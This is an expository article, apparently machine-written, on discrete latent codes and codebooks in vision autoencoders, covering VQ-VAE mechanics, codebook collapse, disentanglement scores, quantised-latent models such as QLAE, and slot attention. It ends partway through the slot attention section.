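# Discrete latent codes for object properties in vision models, and what they cost for position and pose

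## Latent codes, codebooks and the case for discrete symbols

A discrete latent code is a compressed description of an image made up of entries from a fixed, learned list, much as a sentence is made up of words from a dictionary. Most vision networks instead describe images internally with long rows of decimal numbers that can take any value. These rows suit computation, but a person can rarely tell what any one number stands for. Some researchers have therefore built models that describe images internally with symbols, hoping that one symbol would come to stand for red, another for a cube, and so on. People could then read, check and edit what the model represents. The approach suits colour and shape better than position or pose (an object's orientation), which vary smoothly.

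### Encoders, decoders and latent codes

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained to compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder turns the pixels into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from those numbers. The code is called "latent" because it doesn't appear in the data and the networks learn it during training. Training compares each rebuilt image with the original and adjusts both networks to reduce the difference, so it requires no labels. Because the latent code is much smaller than the image, the encoder must keep the information most useful for rebuilding the image and drop the rest.

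In a simple example, each picture in a set shows one coloured shape on a grey floor. The pictures vary in four ways, called factors: shape (cube, sphere or cylinder), colour (red, blue or green), size and horizontal position. Shape and colour are discrete factors with three values each, while size and horizontal position are continuous and can take any value within a range. The values of these four factors are enough to redraw any picture in the set, so a latent code needs only one part for each factor. Disentanglement is the degree to which a latent code has separate parts for separate factors.

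Ordinary training does not require such a code. Suppose a picture has position 0.2 and size 0.6. An encoder could store those numbers, or it could store their sum, 0.8, and their difference, −0.4. The decoder can recover position as half the sum of the stored numbers and size as half their difference, so the rebuilt picture and the training score are the same, even though neither stored number stands for position or size. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) explain that many different sets of latent numbers fit the same data, and that the data alone do not determine which set matches the true factors. They also trained a plain autoencoder on Shapes3D, a standard set of rendered shapes, and found that each latent number reduced the uncertainty about each factor by only a small amount.

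Besides mixing, a second difficulty is that the numbers are continuous. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) point out in *Codebook Features*, a study of language models, that no feature in a continuous vector is ever fully off. A small activation that looks like noise may still carry information that later layers use.

### The CLEVR scenes

Much of the work on discrete codes for objects uses computer-rendered scenes like the imaginary one above. The best known come from *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of 100,000 images built to test visual reasoning. Each image shows three to ten simple objects on a ground plane and comes with an exact record of every object's properties and location, so researchers can compare a model's description with the truth. For *Neural Systematic Binder* (2022), Singh, Kim and Ahn made three variants with larger objects, so that shape and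 texture show clearly.

| Dataset | Shapes | Colours | Materials | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 values | varies |
| CLEVR-Easy | 3 | 8 | fixed | fixed | varies |
| CLEVR-Hard | 3 | 137 | 2 | varies | varies |
| CLEVR-Tex | 4 | part of the material | 57 | not listed as a factor | varies |

Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024) use the same three variants in *Neural Language of Thought Models* and count 58 materials in CLEVR-Tex, the textured one. That variant descends from ClevrTex, a harder dataset that Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht (2021) describe in *ClevrTex*. It has 60 photographic materials, such as brickwork and fabric, and four shapes, including a monkey's head. ClevrTex combines discrete and continuous factors. The program that renders the scenes picks an object's shape, material and one of three sizes from lists, but the two floor coordinates can take any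 value between −3 and 3, and the rotation any value between 0 and 360 degrees.

### The VQ-VAE, step by step

The standard way to make a latent code discrete is the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). The model keeps a codebook, a learned list of K vectors. Each entry is a code, its place in the list is its index, and the vector stored there is its prototype vector. The model replaces each encoder output z with the nearest of the prototype vectors e₁ to e_K, which it passes to the decoder. This replacement is called vector quantisation, and it chooses the index k that minimises the distance ‖z − e_k‖.

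A codebook with four codes and two numbers per vector is small enough to work by hand. Let the encoder put out (0.9, 0.2).

| Index | Prototype vector | Squared distance from (0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.01 + 0.64 = 0.65 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85 |

Code 1 is nearest, so the decoder receives (1, 0). It would also receive (1, 0) for an encoder output of (0.95, 0.1), so quantisation discards the difference between the two outputs.

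For images, the encoder outputs a grid of vectors, and the model looks up a code for each cell. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues turned a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 codes from a codebook of 512. Each code takes nine bits, so the grid needs about 43 times fewer bits than the raw image, and the reconstructed images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, the discrete model needed 4.67 bits per dimension to describe the data, against 4.51 for a comparable autoencoder with continuous latents (lower is better). Earlier discrete methods had done worse, and one that the team ran for comparison scored 5.14.

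Training has to adjust three things at once: the encoder, the decoder and the codebook. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, accordingly has three terms. With x for the image, x̂ for its reconstruction and e for the chosen prototype vector, Wu and colleagues write it in this form:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

The reconstruction term, ‖x − x̂‖², trains the encoder and decoder to copy the image well. The other two terms both measure the distance between the encoder output z and the chosen prototype vector, and differ only in which of the two they move. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats whatever is in the brackets as a constant. The codebook term therefore keeps z fixed and pulls the prototype vector towards it. The commitment term keeps the prototype vector fixed and pulls z towards it, which stops the encoder output from drifting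 away from a codebook that trains more slowly. In the worked example, both distances are 0.05, and a training step of size 0.1 on the codebook term would move code 1 from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04).

Van den Oord and colleagues set β, the weight of the commitment term, to 0.25, and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made no difference to their results. Many later models, including Wu and colleagues' model, drop the codebook term and set each prototype vector to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

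Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the loss would change if some number changed slightly, but the lookup gives no useful gradient. If the encoder's output moves from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.91, 0.2), the decoder still receives (1, 0), and the reconstruction loss does not change. The VQ-VAE works around this with the straight-through gradient. The training procedure computes the gradient at the decoder's input, (1, 0), and applies it unchanged to the encoder's output, (0.9, 0.2). If a larger second number would improve the reconstruction, training adjusts the encoder to raise the 0.2. Once that number passes 0.5, code 3 at (1, 1) becomes the nearest, and the symbol changes.

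The trick is an approximation, and *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes the resulting gradients as biased but effective. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*, show that, for a smooth enough decoder, the squared error in the gradient grows at most in proportion to the squared distance between the encoder output and the prototype vector that replaces it. Prototype vectors close to the encoder's outputs therefore give both better reconstructions and better training signals.

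### Codebook collapse

A codebook may have 512 entries and the model may use only a few dozen of them. This is codebook collapse, which Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, define as a large fraction of the code vectors going unused in training. It follows from the way the codebook learns. Only the code that wins a lookup moves. A prototype vector that is never the nearest stays where it is, while the encoder's outputs keep drifting as training goes on. A bad start makes things worse: in the synthetic experiments of *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025), the standard methods avoided collapse only when the codebook began with roughly the same distribution as the encoder's outputs. (Van den Oord and colleagues also write of "posterior collapse", but they mean a different failure, in which a powerful decoder ignores the latent code altogether.)

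Researchers often measure the problem with perplexity, which *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) describes as the effective number of active codes. It is the exponential of the entropy of code use. Four codes used equally often have a perplexity of 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of lookups and the other three for 1% each, perplexity drops to about 1.2, even though all four are still used.

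The usual fix is to restart dead codes. Wu and colleagues count how often the encoder picks each code and, when the count falls below a threshold, move the code next to one of the encoder's current outputs. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* reports gains from a similar reset, and further gains from shortening the prototype vectors from 64 numbers to 16 while adding codes to keep the total budget the same. Other methods push the codebook's distribution towards that of the encoder's outputs, or move unused codes along with the ones the encoder picks. These fixes now work at large scale. In *NSVQ*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept all 65,536 codes of a codebook in use on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and so did the older method they used for comparison.

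Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the codebook with the smallest possible quantisation error uses every code, but that a codebook that uses every code can still represent its inputs poorly. Neither code use nor quantisation error measures whether the codes are meaningful, so a codebook could score perfectly on both and still be unreadable.

### The argument for symbols

The case that discrete codes are easier to inspect than continuous vectors has three premises.

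1. A person can read a finite list from end to end.
2. The same code recurs across images, so what a person learns about it in one image carries over to others.
3. A person can swap one code for another and look at the effect, or pass the code to a symbolic program.

First, a person can go through all 512 codes in a codebook, collect the pieces of images that share each one, and look for what they have in common. Nobody could do this for every possible vector of decimal numbers. *Augmenting Vision Language Pretraining by Learning Codebook with Visual Semantics* (2022) does this for eight codes picked at random and finds a distinct visual pattern behind each. A finite codebook also limits how much hidden information a code can carry. An index out of 512 holds at most nine bits, while a decimal number can hold extra information in its further decimal places.

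Because the same discrete codes recur across images, we can compare them exactly by checking whether their indices match. Two red cubes in two images will produce continuous vectors that are close but not equal, so someone has to choose a threshold for counting them as the same.

Johnson and colleagues pair every question in CLEVR with a small symbolic program. For "How many red things are there?" the program starts with the set of all objects, keeps those whose colour is red, and counts them. It runs on the dataset's own records, where colour is one of eight named values. If a vision model produced an index for each object's colour, and a person had worked out which index meant red, the same program could run on the model's output. If the model produced a row of decimals instead, some rule would first have to turn it into a colour name. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes continuous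 encodings as easier to learn and more expressive, and discrete ones as harder to learn but easier to understand and to fit to a task.

Tamkin and colleagues tested both reading and swapping codes, though on sequences of digits rather than images. They trained a small network on the output of an artificial machine with 100 states and placed codebooks inside its layers. Single codes identified single states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When the researchers replaced the active codes with those of another state, the network's predictions shifted almost entirely to what that other state would produce. This is strong evidence that the codes affected the network's predictions in the way their interpretations implied. However, this network, which allowed one code at a time in each codebook, followed the machine's rules only 63.7% of the time, compared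 with 96.8% for the same network without codebooks. A version that combined 128 codes at a time reached 95.8%, but a reader would then have to interpret 128 codes at once.

### A finite list need not be a meaningful one

A person could go through a codebook, but that does not guarantee that each entry will mean something. A VQ-VAE is trained to produce good reconstructions, so a code can help rebuild pixels without matching anything a person has a word for. Meaning may also lie in combinations of codes. A codebook of 512 entries can fill a grid of 1,024 cells in 512 to the power of 1,024 ways, and if a code's meaning depends on its neighbours, reading the list will not settle what the model represents. Van den Oord and colleagues raise this possibility for speech. They matched each of 128 speech codes to its likeliest phoneme (a basic sound of the language) and got 49.3% of the phonemes right,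 compared with 7.2% for random codes, which shows that the codes had captured something about phonemes without any labels. They add that a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it, in which case a one-to-one match would understate what the codes contain.

Studies of larger image models support this worry. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to find which codes matter for a given concept in image generators that use codebooks. Picking the codes that appear most often in pictures of dogs tends to pick out background such as sky or terrain as well, so they trained a separate classifier on the grids of codes and traced which codes its answers depended on. With the neutral prompt "doctor", codes tied to white doctors appeared 8.55 times per image and codes tied to Black doctors 2.32 times, a bias that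 an auditor would want to know about. But they needed the classifier to learn what the codes meant, because reading the codebook would not have revealed it.

What a code represents also depends on how the model is trained. *Image Understanding Makes for A Good Tokenizer for Image Generation* (2024) compares two codebooks on four categories of picture: golden retrievers, pirate ships, valleys and sea anemones. In VQGAN, a relative of the VQ-VAE, several categories shared each code. In a model trained to reproduce the features of an image-understanding network instead of pixels, pictures of the same category grouped together and the codes had clearer meanings. Both codebooks were finite, so finiteness cannot explain the difference. The comparison is only suggestive, because it rests on plots of four categories.

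In a standard VQ-VAE, each code belongs to one cell of the grid, so even a code with a clear meaning describes a patch of the image rather than an object. This is Wu and colleagues' main objection to using such codes for scenes, since the things that vary in a scene are properties of objects. A red cube that covers 40 by 40 pixels of a 128-by-128 image spans about a hundred cells of the 32-by-32 grid, and no single code stands for the cube or its redness. One code may describe a stretch of red beside a dark edge, another a highlight, and another a corner with some floor in it. To turn the cube blue, a person would have to find all hundred codes and replace each with one that changes only the colour and keeps the edge, highlight or corner, and the codebook may not contain such a code.

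This also weakens the premise about recurrence. According to *Channel-wise Vector Quantization* (2026), patch codes overlap heavily within and between images, because patches resemble one another. A recurring code may therefore mean only that two images both contain plain grey floor.

The codes do not have to form a grid. Van den Oord and colleagues also compressed whole frames from a video-game environment into three codes, each from its own codebook of 512 entries, and the reconstructions kept much of the room's layout and textures. Those codes covered the whole picture, but nothing in the training tied any of them to one object or property. *Neural Concept Binder* accordingly classes the VQ-VAE as discrete but neither inspectable nor revisable. For a code to mean "this object is red", the model needs a part of the latent code for each object (a slot) and, within each slot, a segment for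 each property (a block). Training must also encourage the model to keep colour in one block and shape in another.

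## Why restricting a model to discrete values can separate one property from another

Training an autoencoder to reconstruct images doesn't require it to store size and position in separate latent numbers, but restricting each number to a short list of values often separates them. Researchers have tried several versions of this, mostly with one latent code for the whole image, and they have more evidence that it works than explanations of why.

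### Many latent spaces fit the same images

Requiring the latent numbers to be statistically independent is not enough to separate size from position, even if an object's size and position are themselves independent. Suppose that both follow the same bell curve. A plot of many pictures, with size on one axis and position on the other, is then a round cloud, and turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new numbers that follow the same bell curve and are also independent. If size and position follow other distributions, one can stretch each into a bell curve, turn the axes, and stretch the results back. Every angle gives another latent space that fits the images.

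Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that infinitely many transformations of the true factors produce the same data, a general result that Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) cite in *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*. Even knowing exactly how the true factors are distributed would not help separate them. Barin-Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* that a smooth map can slide points along contours of equal density, which mixes the factors without changing their distribution.

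A method that separates factors without labels needs an inductive bias, a feature of the model or its training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

### How researchers score disentanglement

Most scores start from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Dividing it by the factor's total uncertainty gives normalised mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example with two factors and three latent numbers.

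| NMI | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Position | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Hsu and colleagues built three scores on such tables and named the set InfoMEC, for modularity, explicitness and compactness.

Modularity (InfoM) is high when each latent number carries information about only one factor. For each latent number, one divides the largest entry in its column by the column's sum, which gives 0.9, 0.86 and 1.0 here. The average is then rescaled so that the worst possible result is 0. With n_s factors and n_z latent numbers,

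InfoM = (average over latents of [largest NMI ÷ sum of NMI] − 1/n_s) ÷ (1 − 1/n_s)

The example scores 0.84. Compactness (InfoC) applies the same calculation to the rows, with n_z in place of n_s, and is high when each factor is held in a single latent number. The example scores 0.55 because position is spread across two latent numbers. Explicitness (InfoE) measures how much of the uncertainty about each factor a simple linear model can remove using all the latent numbers. Hsu and colleagues rank modularity first and compactness last, since a model with more active latent numbers than factors cannot be perfect at both.

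The mutual information gap (MIG), an older score that also appears often, subtracts the second-largest entry in each factor's row from the largest. This gives 0.8 for colour and 0.1 for position, or 0.45 on average. MIG measures compactness, so a model's MIG can rise without the model becoming more modular.

DCI, from Eastwood and Williams (2018), stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. It trains a predictor for each factor and records how much the predictor relies on each latent number. A latent number's disentanglement is 1 + Σ P_k log_F P_k, where F is the number of factors and P_k is the share of the latent number's importance that belongs to factor k. With two factors, a latent number that matters to only one of them scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.53. Hsu and colleagues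 object that the predictors are usually decision trees and that the scores depend heavily on the trees' maximum depth. In their experiments, however, DCI and InfoMEC ranked models similarly for modularity, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Why a grid resists rotation

Friede and colleagues compared discrete latent codes with those of a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds noise between the encoder and the decoder. For each latent number, a standard VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a variance, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian (bell curve) they define. Training also penalises differences between these Gaussians and a fixed standard one. The β-VAE, a common baseline, multiplies this penalty by a factor β. A noisy draw for one picture can fall where another picture is encoded, and the reconstruction error is smaller if the two look alike, so training tends to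 place similar pictures close together.

If two latent variables have equal variances, the noise around each image in latent space is circular and looks the same from every angle. Rotating the space by 30 degrees, with the decoder undoing the rotation, would then keep similar images close together and leave both the reconstructions and the penalty unchanged. Friede and colleagues prove that this holds whenever two variances match. If the variances differ, the noise is elliptical, and because a standard VAE can produce only ellipses aligned with its axes, a rotation would no longer leave both unchanged. Variances are likely to match when two factors change the image to a similar degree, as horizontal and vertical position do.

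In Friede and colleagues' discrete version, each latent number chooses among m categories (64 in their experiments). The encoder gives each category a weight α_j. The model then adds random noise g_j to the logarithm of each weight and turns the results into shares that sum to one:

y_j = exp(log α_j + g_j) ÷ Σ_k exp(log α_k + g_k)

The Gumbel-softmax is a smooth approximation of picking one category at random, and it lets gradients pass through the choice. Categories have no natural order, so the researchers place them at equal intervals on a line, with values v_j from 0 to 1, and pass the decoder the weighted average Σ_j v_j y_j, where y_j is the weight on category j. With five categories at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, weights of 0.1 on the second and 0.9 on the third give 0.475. During training, nearly all the weight moves to one category, and the latent number settles at a point such as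 0.5.

The possible values of two such latent numbers form a square grid. Only quarter turns, which swap or reverse the axes, map the grid onto itself. A turn of 30 or 45 degrees would move most points off it. A point's nearest neighbours lie along the axes, and its diagonal neighbours are about 1.41 times as far away. If the most similar pictures usually differ in only one factor, placing them on nearest-neighbour points lines up the factors with the axes. Friede and colleagues offer that condition as a hypothesis. They argue that even smooth changes appear in steps in an image made of pixels.

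An experiment tested this argument on images of a circle whose horizontal and vertical positions vary. It compared 50 Gaussian models with 50 discrete ones, each with two latent numbers and trained from the same random seeds. Even the Gaussian models with the best MIG scores had rotated latent spaces, while more than a quarter of the discrete latent spaces lay parallel to the axes. A grid therefore makes alignment more likely without guaranteeing it. The experiment also shows that discrete codes can help separate two position coordinates, although how precisely they can record a position is a different question.

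The discrete model beat the Gaussian one in 31 of 36 comparisons, across six standard datasets and six scores, with 300 training runs of each model per dataset. Median MIG rose by between 50% and 336% on every dataset except SmallNORB, a set of greyscale images of objects that vary in category, lighting and two viewing angles. Viewing angle alone is unlikely to explain the exception, because Cars3D varies the same two angles and the discrete model did better on it. The large percentage gains start from a low base, and the 336% gain, on a set of simple shapes called dSprites, brought the median MIG to 17.4 out of 100.

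A further result links the gains to discreteness itself. Some models got stuck with latent numbers between grid points, and these models separated the factors less well. Friede and colleagues measured how much the loss changes when each latent number is rounded to a single category, then picked the models with the smallest change. On dSprites, this raised the score from 21.7, the median for their best discrete method, to 39.5 without labels. Selecting models this way did not help everywhere, and they report that the link between the rounding measure and disentanglement scores is not strong.

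### A separate short list for each latent number

Hsu and colleagues took a more direct route with latent quantisation and built it into a model called QLAE, the quantised-latent autoencoder. Each latent number has its own codebook of ten learned scalars. If c_j is the encoder's output for latent number j and V_j is that latent's codebook, the model replaces c_j with the nearest entry:

z_j = the v in V_j that minimises |c_j − v|

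Each codebook starts with ten evenly spaced values from −0.5 to 0.5, so an output of 0.30 is initially rounded to the nearest value, about 0.28. Training then adjusts these values. For Shapes3D, a dataset whose pictures vary in six factors, the model uses twelve latent numbers, each with its own ten-value codebook. The model therefore stores only 120 values, but they can combine into a trillion codes.

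QLAE uses each scalar in many codes, so changing one scalar during training changes every code that contains it. By contrast, training a VQ-VAE can change one prototype vector without changing the others. Because each scalar value in QLAE affects many different images, decoding is easier if the value means the same thing in all of them.

A flexible decoder could still learn a different meaning for every combination of discrete values. Hsu and colleagues discourage this with unusually strong weight decay. It shrinks the networks' weights towards zero, which favours simple mappings. They conjecture that the simplest mapping from a grid-like latent space to the images will be the true one or close to it.

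QLAE was tested on four datasets. Shapes3D shows a shape in a coloured room, MPI3D a real robot arm, Isaac3D a simulated robot arm, and Falcor3D a single scene under changing light and camera positions. Averaged over the four, QLAE reached a modularity of 0.76, compared with 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.40 for a plain autoencoder. Its explicitness was slightly higher than β-VAE's (0.84 against 0.81) and its compactness lower (0.50 against 0.55). Each latent number was thus more likely than in β-VAE to encode only one factor, but each factor was more likely to be spread over several latent numbers, so reading off an object's colour might require two or three of them.

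Ablations, which remove or change one part of a model at a time, show that the result depended on several parts working together. Average modularity fell to 0.63 without strong weight decay and to 0.68 when all latent numbers shared one codebook, although sharing did no harm on Shapes3D (0.96 against 0.95). The plain autoencoder scored 0.40 even with its own tuned weight decay, so weight decay did little without quantisation. Quantisation also raised modularity from 0.50 to 0.63 in a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

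Hsu and colleagues say that, beyond these intuitions, they do not understand why their method performs so well. They suggest studying how QLAE spreads the data over its latent space and how weight decay affects this spread.

### A shared list and a penalty for dependence

Ten values per latent number may be too many for one factor and too few for another. Shapes3D, for example, has four object shapes but fifteen camera orientations. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) therefore gives all latent numbers one shared codebook of 64 scalars, so its model, FactorQVAE, can use a few values for one factor and many for another. On Isaac3D, the latent numbers for lighting direction, which has six values, used more of the codebook than the one for wall colour, which has four. Different factors used mostly different entries.

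FactorQVAE replaces separate codebooks with a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far a set of latent numbers is from being independent. Calculating it exactly is impractical, so Baykal and colleagues use an older method in which they encode a batch of pictures and shuffle each latent number separately across the batch. This breaks any link between the numbers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones. If it succeeds, the latent numbers must depend on one another, and training penalises the encoder. Gradients must pass through the choice of code for this to work, so the model samples codes with the Gumbel-softmax and makes nearer codes more likely.

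The penalty raised modularity from 0.69 to 0.84 on Shapes3D and from 0.51 to 0.68 on Isaac3D, but only from 0.31 to 0.33 on MPI3D. How the results compare with QLAE's depends on the dataset and the score.

| Dataset | InfoM, QLAE | InfoM, FactorQVAE | DCI disentanglement, QLAE | DCI disentanglement, FactorQVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Isaac3D | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
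| MPI3D | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The QLAE in this comparison may be weaker than the original. Its modularity on Shapes3D is 0.71, whereas Hsu and colleagues found 0.95. Baykal and colleagues list 16 values per codebook and no weight decay for their QLAE. In the original ablation, QLAE without weight decay scored a similar 0.69 on Shapes3D. On MPI3D, both discrete models scored below β-VAE's modularity of 0.39. Baykal and colleagues conclude that no method they tried handles MPI3D acceptably and suggest combining discrete and continuous representations.

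Baykal and colleagues also varied the codebook on Shapes3D. When each entry was a vector of 8 numbers instead of a scalar, FactorQVAE's modularity dropped from 0.84 to 0.59, and with 16 numbers to 0.51, while reconstructions improved slightly. Doubling the number of scalars from 64 to 128 lowered modularity from 0.84 to 0.68. That drop is about as large as the gain from their penalty, although they call the model resistant to codebook size.

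### Reruns and successors

Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), in *Tripod*, tested coarseness directly. Their model rounds each latent number to one of 12 fixed, evenly spaced values, so it has no codebook to learn. It also penalizes dependence between latent numbers, and decoders in which changing one latent number alters the effect of another. Average modularity over the four QLAE datasets was 0.78. Removing either penalty lowered it to 0.70 or 0.73, while raising the number of values from 12 to 144 lowered it to 0.56. The model with 144 values was still discrete, so this is the strongest evidence that having few values matters.

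A coarse grid made the factors harder to predict on MPI3D, where the robot arm can take 40 positions along each of two axes. A finer grid, with 144 values, made them easier to predict from the whole latent code, raising explicitness from 0.84 to 0.97. It also mixed the factors more within the code, lowering modularity from 0.64 to 0.43.

Both later papers also retrained QLAE, so its modularity can be compared with that of continuous rivals in three separate tests. (β-TCVAE is a relative of β-VAE that penalises only total correlation.)

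| Test | Continuous rival | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, QLAE, 2023 | β-VAE | 0.95 vs 0.59 | 0.78 vs 0.60 | 0.61 vs 0.45 | 0.71 vs 0.71 |
| Hsu and colleagues, *Tripod*, 2024 | β-TCVAE | 0.86 vs 0.68 | 0.72 vs 0.65 | 0.52 vs 0.45 | 0.62 vs 0.71 |
| Baykal and colleagues, 2024 | β-VAE | 0.71 vs 0.62 | 0.52 vs 0.49 | 0.31 vs 0.39 | not tested |

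QLAE, whose score comes first in each cell, led in eight of these eleven comparisons, tied in one and lost two. Its lead was smaller in the reruns than in the original paper. In these comparisons it never led on Falcor3D, the dataset in which six of the seven factors are coordinates of a lamp or a camera. That connection may be chance, because QLAE did lead on Falcor3D by DCI score in the 2023 test (0.50 against 0.32).

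*Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad, 2026) describes a discrete model with the best average on five of the six InfoMEC and DCI scores over four datasets, roughly 5 to 10% ahead of the next-best method on the main ones. The model gives each part of the latent code a fixed random vector as a label, combines this with a value vector from a shared codebook, and passes the sum of the labelled pairs to the decoder. Because these codebook entries are vectors, the advantage of scalars that Baykal and colleagues found may not hold for every design.

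*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) adapts QLAE from image benchmarks to robot control. It keeps the separate scalar codebook for each latent number and the heavy penalty on weights.

### What theory can guarantee

Barin-Pacela and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, coarse versions of continuous factors can be recovered when the exact factors cannot. For example, objects in a set of pictures might often appear to the left of the midline and rarely to the right, with an abrupt change in frequency at the midline whatever the object's size. A smooth, reversible map from factors to images can bend and stretch the space, but it cannot create or remove such a jump. If every factor has at least one jump whose location does not depend on the other factors, the jumps form a grid. If a model learns latent variables in which the jumps again line up with the axes,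 those variables identify the cell of the original grid that each picture came from, up to the order and direction of the axes, but not the position within the cell.

The theorem allows the factors to be correlated, as colour and shape are for bananas. But it requires real jumps in the data, and it places the boundaries between discrete values at those jumps. QLAE and *Tripod* choose their values without detecting such jumps, so the theorem does not explain their success. At most, the theorem makes it plausible that a coarse description is easier to identify than an exact one.

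*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turns the theorem into a training method called Cliff. It rewards latent numbers whose density changes steeply at a few points, provided those points don't move when the other latent numbers change. On images of two coloured balls, whose coordinates had such jumps in density built in, the latent numbers had an average correlation of 71% with the true coordinates, compared with 61% for the better of two rival methods. On Shapes3D, adding Cliff to a β-VAE raised DCI disentanglement from 70 to 80 out of 100. Cliff's latent numbers remain continuous during training, so some of the benefit of a grid seems to be available without rounding.

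### Benchmarks made of discrete factors

The standard datasets may favour discrete models. Shapes3D has 8 object sizes and 15 camera orientations, all evenly spaced, and Isaac3D has 8 horizontal positions for the robot arm. The programs that made these datasets used fixed lists of values, even for factors that are continuous in the world. A model restricted to 10 or 12 values per latent number also uses a small, fixed set, so its success might depend on this similarity and disappear on real-world images.

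Hsu and colleagues raise this concern about their own work. They reply that QLAE could represent factors with up to 40 values, four times the size of its codebooks, by using several latent numbers for one factor. They also call for benchmarks with continuous factors. Their reply does not settle whether QLAE would still outperform continuous models if the factors were truly continuous.

Friede and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that image data are discrete whether or not the underlying factors are. They drew the circle's position from a continuous range, but the horizontal position produced only about 40 distinct images, because a small enough shift changes no pixel. The number of distinct images depends on the resolution and on how the program draws edges, so this defence is weaker for images sharper than their 64-by-64 ones.

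Their own results include a small test of the objection. C-dSprites repeats dSprites but draws each shape's colour from a continuous range. The discrete model's median MIG fell from 17.4 on dSprites to 9.4 on C-dSprites, and its advantage over the Gaussian model shrank from 336% to 50%. These figures imply that the Gaussian model's score rose slightly, from about 4 to about 6. The changes are consistent with the objection, but one pair of datasets and one score cannot settle the question.

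The newer studies have not removed the problem. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues reused Isaac3D and MPI3D. Barin Pacela and colleagues point out that the evenly spaced values in Shapes3D produce steep changes in density once their method smooths the data, which is the pattern Cliff is meant to detect. Their images of balls have continuous coordinates, but the researchers added jumps to them.

These benchmarks are also simple in the number of objects they show. A Shapes3D picture has one object, so a single latent number can stand for "the object's colour". A CLEVR scene with a red cube and a blue sphere has two object colours, so that phrase no longer refers to one factor.

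## One codebook for each property of each object

Researchers use slot attention to describe each object in a scene separately, without labels. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which turns an encoder's features into a small set of vectors called slots. Training usually leads each slot to describe one object. Singh and colleagues later divided each slot into blocks, each meant to hold one property, and Wu and colleagues gave each block its own codebook.

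### How slots divide up an image

The encoder first computes a feature vector for each small region of the image and adds information about the region's location. Each slot starts as a random draw from the same Gaussian, whose mean and spread the model learns, so no slot is initially reserved for a type of object or a part of the image. The model then runs a sequence of four steps, usually three times.

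1. It compares every feature with every slot. Learned linear maps turn each feature x_i into a key k(x_i) and a value v(x_i), and each slot s_j into a query q(s_j). The match score is M_ij = k(x_i)·q(s_j) ÷ √D, where D is the length of these vectors.
2. For each feature, it turns the scores into shares that sum to one across the slots: a_ij = exp(M_ij) ÷ Σ_l exp(M_il).
3. For each slot, it averages the values of all the features, weighted by the slot's shares: u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) ÷ Σ_i a_ij.
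4. It updates each slot. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network for mixing old and new information, combines the slot's previous content with u_j, and another small network refines the result.

The second step makes the slots compete for each feature, since a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. In ordinary attention, the shares would sum to one across the features, so every slot could draw heavily on the same feature. The invented example below has two slots and three features, two from a cube and one from a sphere.

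| Feature | Score, slot A | Score, slot B | Share, slot A | Share, slot B | Weight in slot A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, front | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Cube, edge | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Sphere | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Cube features make up 93% of slot A's update, so the updated slot will tend to match cube features better in the next round and take a larger share of them. Locatello and colleagues plotted the shares after each round and found that a slot often covered parts of several objects after the first round and a single object after the second.

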